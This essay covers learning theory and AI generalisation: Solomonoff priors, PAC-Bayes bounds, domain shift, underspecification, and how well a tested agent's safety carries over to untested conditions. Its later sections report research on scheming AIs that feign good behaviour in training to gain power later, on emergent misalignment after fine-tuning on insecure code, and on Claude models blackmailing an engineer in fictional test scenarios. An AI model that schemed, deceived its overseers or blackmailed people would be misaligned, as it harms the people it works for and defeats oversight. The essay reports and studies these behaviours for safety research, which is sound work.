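The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the usual defence that changing the universal computer changes the error bound only by a constant, and that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of computer. The constant depends on the length of a program that makes one computer imitate another.

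However, the constant can be as large as we like, and it matters when data are limited. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) contrasts "natural" computers with "gruesome" ones, named after Goodman's grue. On a gruesome computer, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter than the program for all zeros. If we swap the two program lengths in the earlier example, the probability of another zero falls from 0.94 to 0.06. Both computers have the same long-run guarantee, so the guarantee gives us no reason to prefer either prediction for the eleventh bit.

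Defenders answer both objections by saying that priors based on different computers converge as data accumulate, and that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies undermine each other. The exact priors converge because they agree about which events have probability zero. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case they are not guaranteed to converge.

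Advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior also gives very little guidance unless it specifies a computer. Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer and some limit on its running time. He thinks people would do better to work out which bias their method has and where that bias is appropriate.

### A prior relative to available information

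Ebtekar and colleagues (September 2026) defend a version of Solomonoff's prior meant to answer the objection about language. They begin with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. These observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, and exactly one in 19 of those functions returns each possible value at 0.

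Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the added product is zero at all three observed points. In arithmetic that wraps round after 18, as a clock does after 12, this function gives 9 at 0. Learning theory gives no reason to prefer the simpler guess. That guess belongs to the class of straight lines, ax + b, and the other function belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 19² = 361 members. Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic class to fit the observations, so it looks contrived, but a learner who had started with it would have the same guarantee as one who had started with straight lines.

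They also cite the result that a class of rules keeps the same VC dimension if every rule's labels are reversed on the same chosen set of cases. In the worked case, the developer could make a second class from its rules for filtering harmful actions by reversing every answer when the new tool is present. Both classes would fit the old examples equally well and have the same guarantees, but each rule and its counterpart in the other class would disagree about every action that used the new tool.

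Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past experience cannot be the ultimate justification for expecting some kinds of function rather than others. Suppose we have seen the complete solution to each of several earlier problems. We can number all the possible solutions and treat the series of problems as one large function that maps each problem's place in the series to the number of its solution. The original counting argument then applies, and every possible solution to the next problem fits the past equally well. The developer's record of 20 earlier agents is a series of this kind.

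They use evolution as an illustration. Each creature in a population is born with some function from the example, and each day only those whose functions return the correct number survive. After three days, all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will live through a fourth day with a new number. Real evolution could do better because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones, so there was a bias before selection began. The proof shows that learning from past problems requires an initial bias. Experience can then improve that bias.

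As a starting point, they recommend favouring methods that are accessible given the information we already have. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy needs only the title to find it. They therefore imagine giving Solomonoff's computer access to everything the forecaster knows or could look up, including programming languages, data and existing AI models, and then measuring the length of programs that can use this information. A program then needs only a few bits to point to a useful language, whichever computer we started with.

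Their main theorem is that this forecaster's loss exceeds any rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's program contains and the forecaster lacks, plus a small constant. A program with next year's sports results built in would win easily, but nobody can write it now. They also prove that no short program can be expected to generate much information of this kind, even using random numbers. They conclude that no realistic method can do substantially better.

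The theorem compares forecasters and does not guarantee that any of them is accurate, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. Given all the available information, the ideal forecast for the million new tasks might be close to even odds, in which case the theorem would mean only that no forecaster could do much better.

The defence partly answers the complaint about language, since the forecaster's information now gives a reason to choose one language over another. "Saferous" behaviour, which is safe except under some untested condition, remains a problem. As with grue, an exception that takes 20 extra bits to describe starts out about a million times less probable, but there may be about a million exceptions of that length, and their combined probability could matter.

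Sterkenburg and Neth wrote before this version appeared, but their objections about computability still apply to it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs at once and gives each a share of the computing time based on its length. A 100-bit program would get one part in 2¹⁰⁰. They acknowledge that the theorem applies only to loss measured in bits. If we count wrong yes-or-no predictions, some sequence makes the ideal forecaster wrong every time, while either always answering yes or always answering no, depending on the sequence, would be right at least half the time.

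The ideal forecaster also leaves open how much a record on old tasks shows about new ones. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a long run of zeros followed by new data. If the forecaster treats the new data as a continuation of the run, its probability for a 1 falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If it treats the new data as a separate episode and uses the run only as background information, the probability never falls below some fixed amount. Continuing is better for keeping total loss low over both periods, while restarting gives a separate guarantee for the new period. A developer worried about the million new tasks in particular has reason to restart, and would then remain less confident however many old tasks had gone well.

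### Naming the assumption

On either account, someone who vouches for the agent has to say what connects the tested tasks to the untested ones. For claim A, that the failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool, the connection is the random draw, which the developer arranged and can check.

On the local view, claim B, that the rate is low on tasks from a different distribution, must be supported by a fact about this agent and the new tool. For example, the developer might say that every deletion must pass the same permission check, whichever tool requests it, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code around the model. Or the developer might say that the agent has learned to judge the consequences of its actions, not just to recognise familiar tools. This is harder to establish, but the developer could train a trial version of the agent without one of the old tools and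 see how it behaves when first given that tool.

On the universal view, the developer has to say what information the prior draws on and why, given that information, "harmless on both kinds of task" is a shorter description of the agent than the alternatives. Nobody can calculate the ideal answer, so in practice the developer would have to defend a particular approximation. Training selected the agent's behaviour, so the developer also needs empirical evidence that the method used to train the neural network favours the same functions as the prior.

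Claim C, that the agent will not fail in any situation, would need an assumption that covers every situation the agent could meet. Neither the permission check nor the trial with an old tool would support such a broad assumption, because the check covers only deletions and the trial covers only one change of tool.

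## Why deep networks generalise, and what that says about their goals, 2016 to 2026

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a method can predict well on unseen cases only if its bias suits them. Deep networks predict well on many kinds of data, so their design and training must together give them a suitable bias. Researchers have been trying to identify this bias since 2016. It matters to the developer in the worked case because many behaviours fit the training data, and the bias determined which of them the developer's agent learned.

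### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks to classify the images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and repeated the training with the same settings. A picture of a truck now gave no clue to its label, so a network could only memorise the labels one by one. The networks still learned nearly all the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

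| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing would score 10% on the test images. The networks could also fit pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

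The result was a problem for bounds based on the capacity of a class of rules, measured for example by its VC dimension. Such a bound depends on the class and the number of examples, and must hold for any labels. With random labels, the Inception network's test accuracy was 90 percentage points below its training accuracy, so a valid bound for that network and number of examples must allow a 90-point gap. With true labels, the same bound can guarantee only that the error is at most about 90%, which is no better than guessing, while the actual error was 14%.

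One reply is that training reaches only a small part of what a network could represent, so the network's effective capacity may be low. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this reply fails because training limited to a simple class of rules would have left many errors on the random labels.

Regularisation also can't explain the results in the table by keeping the networks simple, because Zhang and colleagues had turned it off. Turning on two common forms of it raised the Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

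The test set had shown that the networks classified new images well, but there was no explanation for why they did. The developer is in the same position, with 3,000 clean tests that bound the agent's failure rate but don't show why it behaves well.

### Implicit bias

When many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, the training algorithm ends up at one of them. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. Its tendency to reach some perfect fits rather than others is called implicit bias because nobody designed it in.

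For linear models, this bias is known exactly. Suppose a model scores each proposed deletion as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the customer approved the deletion, x₂ is 1 if the request came through the old tool, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the correct score is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the data perfectly.

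If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes both by the same amount at each step, and they end at ½ each. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, a linear model trained this way from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

The result depends on how people record the data. If an engineer records the old tool as 10 instead of 1, gradient descent ends with a weight of 1/101 on the customer's approval and 10/101 on the tool. The tool then contributes 100/101 of the score and the approval only 1/101. Each model fits its version of the training data perfectly with the smallest possible norm, but the two would treat an approved deletion through a new tool very differently.

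A small norm is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues computed a minimum-norm fit to images of handwritten digits, it had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved.

Gradient descent may not be the main source of the bias in deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting that fitted the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. This suggests that, among the settings that fit, those that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that do not.

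### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to what they called double descent. As a model gets larger, its test error first falls, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Textbooks used to teach only this fall and rise. If the model keeps growing, test error peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

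In a linear model, the peak comes when there are as many weights as examples. Usually only one setting of the weights then fits the data perfectly, and it may be very erratic. With more weights, many settings fit perfectly, so a training method that favours smooth fits can find a smoother one. Wilson reproduces the curve with a linear model and traces it to work from 1989, so it is neither new nor specific to deep networks. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several simpler methods the second descent disappears under a better measure of model size, but they did not address deep learning.

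Double descent explains why a very large network need not overfit, but this explanation holds only if the smooth fits are the accurate ones, which depends on the data.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, allow a different margin for each model in a class. In one simple version, for errors that count as 0 or 1, the following holds for all models h at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

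R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

R(h) is the model's risk, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, and L(h) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model in a code chosen before anyone saw the data. Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior that gives each model a weight of 2 to the power of −L(h), much as Solomonoff's does. The bound is valid for any such code, even if nobody believes the prior, but it is useful only if the trained model has a short description.

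The more general form uses a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, and the distribution's distance from the prior instead of the description length. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies this form to language models used to judge other outputs. Like the rest of this literature, it assumes that the examples are i.i.d.

Storing the small Inception network's weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If someone could compress the network to 1,000 bits without changing its answers, the margin would be 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

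Unlike a capacity bound, this bound can give different results for true and random labels. A list of 50,000 random labels contains about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces the list can almost never be described in fewer. The margin is then above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should when there is nothing to learn. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues found short enough descriptions of networks trained on the true labels to prove that a network's error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

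### Bounds for language models

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bounds for language models with billions of weights. Its method describes a model through instructions for retraining it. A "student" model generates candidate batches of training text, and a "teacher" trained on real text selects one for the student to learn from. The description records only which candidates the teacher selected. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates and repeat the training. Where the two models nearly agree, recording a selection takes very few bits.

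For models trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common ratio, the description takes about one bit per weight. This number falls as models grow, so the bound gets tighter. Qiu and colleagues also find that, among models that predict equally well, the larger ones have shorter descriptions. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass and then loosened, as expected if the model was starting to memorise.

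These bounds limit only the average loss in predicting the next token, and the limit is loose. With one bit per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the formula allows the typical probability of the correct next token to be about half as high on new text as on the training text. The guarantee also covers only the student, not the teacher or any model that developers later post-train from it.

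Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves. A good predictor will predict an account of sabotage as readily as an account of careful work. A harmful command may also be only a few tokens long, so it hardly affects a loss averaged over billions of tokens.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound how often a model completes a task correctly, which comes closer to measuring its conduct. They take a finished model with four billion weights and train it further by rewarding correct answers. Because the original model was fixed before this training, they need to describe only the change to its weights, which they compress drastically. At 95% confidence, their guaranteed accuracy for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries is within 6–11% of the accuracy they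 measured.

The developer could in principle apply the same method to harmful acts, but square-root bounds of this kind are poor at certifying rare failures. To prove a harm rate below one in 1,000 for an agent with a clean training record, the developer would need about 1.5 million training examples, even if the description took no bits. The 3,000 separate tests already give almost exactly that bound, so PAC-Bayes adds no support for claim A, that the failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool.

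It also doesn't support claim B, that the rate is low on tasks from a different distribution. Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail when the kind of task changes, unless someone has labelled examples of the new kind. With such examples, the description length drops out of the calculation, leaving an ordinary test on the new tasks.

### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson thinks that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He recommends a very flexible class of models with a soft preference for simple ones, which rules nothing out. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows for the higher powers. If the data lie on a line, the fitted curve is close to a line, but the same polynomial can also fit pure noise. Zhang and colleagues found this behaviour surprising in networks, but PAC-Bayes bounds describe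 both the polynomial and the networks. Wilson accepts that deep learning is unusual in other ways, such as its ability to learn useful representations of its input.

Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree that this explains why networks generalise. In the older theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class of models to good generalisation. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. How simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it, as the deletion example showed for norms. Compression bounds are small only when the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which depends on the problem.

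Ebtekar and colleagues make the related criticism that a soft preference among the models in a universal class ensures that some model will fit the training data, but protects against overfitting only if the preference happens to suit the problem.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Once someone has found a short description of an accurate network, the bound holds without any assumption that the world is simple, so Wilson is right that the existing mathematics can certify such a network. But the bound doesn't explain why training found a network that was both accurate and compressible. Wilson answers that networks and real-world data share a bias towards short programs. That may be true, but it is a claim about data that researchers have to check in each field.

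Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. Robert Batterman and James Woodward explain success on images by statistical regularities that natural images share. Both accounts suggest that particular networks suit particular kinds of data, which doesn't guarantee that they will generalise well on a new kind.

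### The counting argument about goals

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a trained model probably has the wrong goal, because many goals would lead it to perform well in training and the intended goal is only one of them. Marcus Arvan's argument about misaligned functions has the same form.

Joe Carlsmith examined a version of this argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. It could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. In the strict version of the argument, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well, so training is likely to produce one.

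Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy version and does not rely on the strict one, which he warned would need an account of what neural network training favours. On the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming while earning high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training avoids them. He admits that this reasoning is not especially principled.

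In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every new problem wrong, yet the trained network got new problems right.

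Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained a classifier in the usual way and then looked for bad networks by adding a reward for wrong answers on separate data. The bad networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The normally trained network fitted the training data perfectly and had a test accuracy of 98.5%. Many of the bad networks had weights close to those of the good one, but ordinary training did not end at any of them.

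Belrose and Pope say the argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference. They also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that one could swap for another. In their view, describing an AI's goals is a way of summarising its behaviour, so there are no hidden goals to count. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their criticism of the strict argument succeeds, but it does not justify such a low figure, because refuting an argument for a hypothesis removes a reason to believe it without giving a reason to think it false. Their case that the hypothesis is false relies on a short discussion of how networks learn. They say, for example, that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

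### Counting programs instead of functions

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but said the essay had left out some of the main arguments for expecting scheming. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that the essay should instead have counted programs, or settings of a network's weights, and said that many of these can produce the same function.

In the addition example, suppose a program has room for 20,000 bits and a procedure for adding takes 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 can take any values without affecting the answers, so at least 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs add correctly. Memorising 992 answers takes about 14,200 bits, which leaves at most 5,800 free. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of more than 2¹³⁰⁰⁰. If we count programs this way, the argument predicts that networks generalise.

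The same count could still favour schemers. Suppose two programs have the same ability to plan, and specifying the intended goal takes 300 bits. A schemer can have almost any goal, so those 300 bits are free to vary, but it needs some extra machinery for scheming. Schemers outnumber programs with the intended goal only if that machinery takes fewer than 300 bits.

In later comments on the essay by Belrose and Pope, one participant argues that the machinery would add little to a very capable system, which could already plan and deceive, but accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty. That counts against deception if training favours fast programs. Another participant asks why the argument does not also rule out the successes of deep learning. Assistants trained to follow instructions in English, for instance, can follow them in other languages.

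Belrose and Pope deny that program length is the right framework for neural networks. Hubinger replied that he was using program length as a simple model for reasoning, and that he had no conclusive proof that deception is likely. He has also said he thinks deception is unlikely in models trained only to predict text, and that he worries more about what later training might produce.

Nobody has measured the two quantities that this version of the argument compares, and by the reasoning of Sterkenburg and colleagues both depend on the language the programs are written in. At this point the argument depends little on counting and mainly on which behaviours the training process favours, and by how much.

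### Behaviours that the tests cannot tell apart

The success of deep networks is good evidence that their inductive bias suits the distributions on which people have tested them. It is also a good reason to reject any argument that assumes all functions fitting the training data are equally likely.

It is much weaker evidence about goals. The bad networks in Goldstein's experiment gave wrong answers on new cases from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test set exposed them. But an agent that is safe only with the old tool would pass all the developer's tests. Training can be strongly biased against functions that fail on familiar kinds of cases without being biased at all against ones that fail only on unfamiliar kinds.

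A preference for simple behaviour might help, as it did with addition, where the intended rule was far simpler than a table of answers. But "delete only what the customer has approved" may be no simpler for a network than "delete whatever is requested through the old tool". In the linear example, gradient descent mixed the two rules in proportions that depended on how an engineer had recorded the data. Tests in which approval and use of the old tool always coincided could not have revealed the mixture.

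The developer can sometimes remove this ambiguity by changing the training data. In the linear example, adding one unapproved deletion through the old tool, with a correct score of 0, is enough. The only weights that then fit are 1 for approval and 0 for the tool, so the training method's bias no longer affects the result. A real agent responds to far more than two features, so one such example would not determine its behaviour. But examples that separate what the developer wants from what merely accompanied it in the past are directly relevant to claim B, unlike more tasks of the familiar kind.

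## Learned models in new conditions, 2020 to 2026

Training examples for which two rules give different outputs can determine which rule a model learns, but developers can supply such examples only for conditions they have thought of. For other conditions, they have to rely on mathematical proofs about models under distribution shift and on experiments that test models in changed conditions.

### What can be proved

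In the worked case, the 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the agent's failure rate covers only the familiar tasks. If the developer assumes nothing about the one task in ten that is new, the bound for the whole deployment is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.1%

Even a million more clean tests from the pool would lower this only to 10.0%, but 300 clean tests of the new kind would lower it to about 0.1%, because the combined tests would then have roughly the deployment's mix of old and new tasks. A figure of 0.1% would still allow a 1% failure rate on the new tasks, or 10,000 harmful acts.

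Without such tests, the developer needs some assumption that connects the two kinds of task. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what it has to cover when the model is a classifier. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new one. For any filter in a given class:

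error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + ½d + λ

The distance d is based on how often two filters in the class disagree on old mail and how often they disagree on new mail. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of filters, is ½d. If some pair disagrees about 2% of the old messages and 12% of the new ones, ½d is at least 0.10.

The developer can estimate d without labeling the new messages, by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If the best classifier of a suitable kind gets 45% of the old messages and 45% of the new ones wrong, ½d is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. If it makes no mistakes, ½d is 1 and the bound is useless. The full theorem adds a margin for the error in estimating d from samples.

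The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single filter in the class can achieve on the old and new mail, adding the two error rates together. Suppose 30% of everyone's mail is newsletters, which the old users want and the new user considers spam. The two sets of mail look the same, so d is zero, and a filter may be perfect for the old users. But whichever way a filter classifies a newsletter, it is wrong for either the old users or the new one. So λ is 0.30, which is also the perfect filter's error rate on the new user's mail. This can't be detected from unlabelled messages. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new conditions.

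Both problems affect the developer's filter for harmful actions. If the filter's input includes which tool the agent is using, old and new actions are easy to tell apart and ½d may be 1. Leaving out the tool could reduce d but increase λ. For example, the same delete command might be harmless through an old tool that keeps backups and destructive through the new one, and a filter without that information must misclassify one of the two cases.

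A few labelled examples from the new conditions help. Ben-David and colleagues show that if training gives weight α to errors on new mail and 1 − α to errors on old mail, the weighted error differs from the error on new mail by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). If ½d + λ is 0.4 and α is 0.9, the difference is at most 0.04. However, a large α makes the result depend heavily on the few new examples.

### Models that tie on the test set

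A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested for this by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They also took a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images and finished its training 30 times from different random starts. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

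| Test images | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The smaller networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied about 24 times as much. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little or no indication of its accuracy on the altered ones. On average, any two of the smaller networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images of objects in unusual settings.

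D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

The networks lost different amounts of accuracy on the new images, which suggests that the training data did not fully determine their behaviour and the random seed determined the rest. If the images had only been harder, all the networks should have lost about the same amount. A developer that retrains its agent with a new seed may therefore get the same test results but different behaviour with the new tool. The developer could check for this by training several agents with different seeds and running them all on the new tasks. If they disagree about whether to delete a file, at least one is wrong, and an engineer can investigate. Agreement would be weaker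 evidence, because the agents might share a fault.

In the table, the larger networks did better on ordinary images and on every kind of altered image. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies from 2020 in which larger models with more training data improved on many shifted tests, closely in line with their improvement on ordinary ones. A test score can therefore help predict which of two very different models will do better in new conditions, though it cannot separate models with the same score. But the better model can still lose much of its accuracy, as the larger networks did when they fell from 86% to 52% on objects in unusual settings.

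### The agent that learned to go right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stayed competent in new conditions but pursued the wrong goal, whereas a network that misreads a pixelated image has lost some of its competence. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In their best-known experiment, an agent started at the left of a video-game level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

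When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour fitted at least two goals, "go right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

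Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training reward was for reaching a yellow line, which does not determine whether colour or shape matters. The rewards in all these games were specified correctly, but the training conditions were compatible with more than one goal.

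In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Like the network that learned to add, this agent is evidence against counting arguments, since most strategies that fit its training levels would have failed elsewhere.

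A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A developer can't tell in advance whether a little variety will be enough, as in the coin game, or too little, as in the maze.

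### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on one subject sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

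The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a share of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code.

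Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced it. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

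Nadaf compares two explanations for why training a model on bad examples of a narrow task can change its other behaviour. The model may treat the examples as evidence about what kind of character is writing, and then act as that character everywhere. Or the changes that help it with the narrow task may happen to alter other behaviour. Before training a model with 14 billion weights on bad examples, Nadaf identified patterns of activity in it that distinguished reckless speakers from cautious ones, then blocked those patterns during the training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns made no difference. This supports the first explanation only weakly, because the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

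Later studies found that the effect varies greatly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, on subjects outside the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), the models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to model size. Models fine-tuned on the insecure code dataset had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but they gave more discriminatory answers, which those questions did not measure.

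Some of this variation may come from the measurements. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and the model with the highest score had also lost some of its general ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once when given a few good examples, but most of this rapid recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. So 200 harmless examples may not repair every misaligned model.

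*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more worrying result for the developer, from models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, appeared aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when the instructions at the start of a conversation mentioned coding, it gave misaligned answers, and it did so more often the more insecure code its training data contained. This is a real example of "saferous" behaviour, which is safe except under a condition that the tests lacked.

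### Values that carried over

The same breadth can be useful if the narrow training is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios. The scenarios gave a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

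Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller dataset did equally well, although it was less like the test. It consisted of ordinary conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model had no tools and faced no temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

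In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from training on such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence that training can improve behaviour in situations quite unlike the training data. They probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers compared many datasets on the same few scenarios and kept the best, but this selection is unlikely to account for a fall from 22% to 1%. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios.

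Several other studies of 2026 also found that good behaviour carried over:

- *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that agents trained to respect limits on what they were authorised to do broke them less often on new tasks, even when the wording or scope of the permission changed. When the permission became broader, the agents made use of it, so they had not just learned to do less.
- In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on a narrow set of good examples made a model safer on categories of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data.
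- *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. The researchers had expected to lose most of them.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on the training tasks, but had considerably more difficulty extending the safe behaviour to new tasks. It suggests this is because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For example, an agent might learn how to delete files with any tool before it learns which deletions are safe with each.

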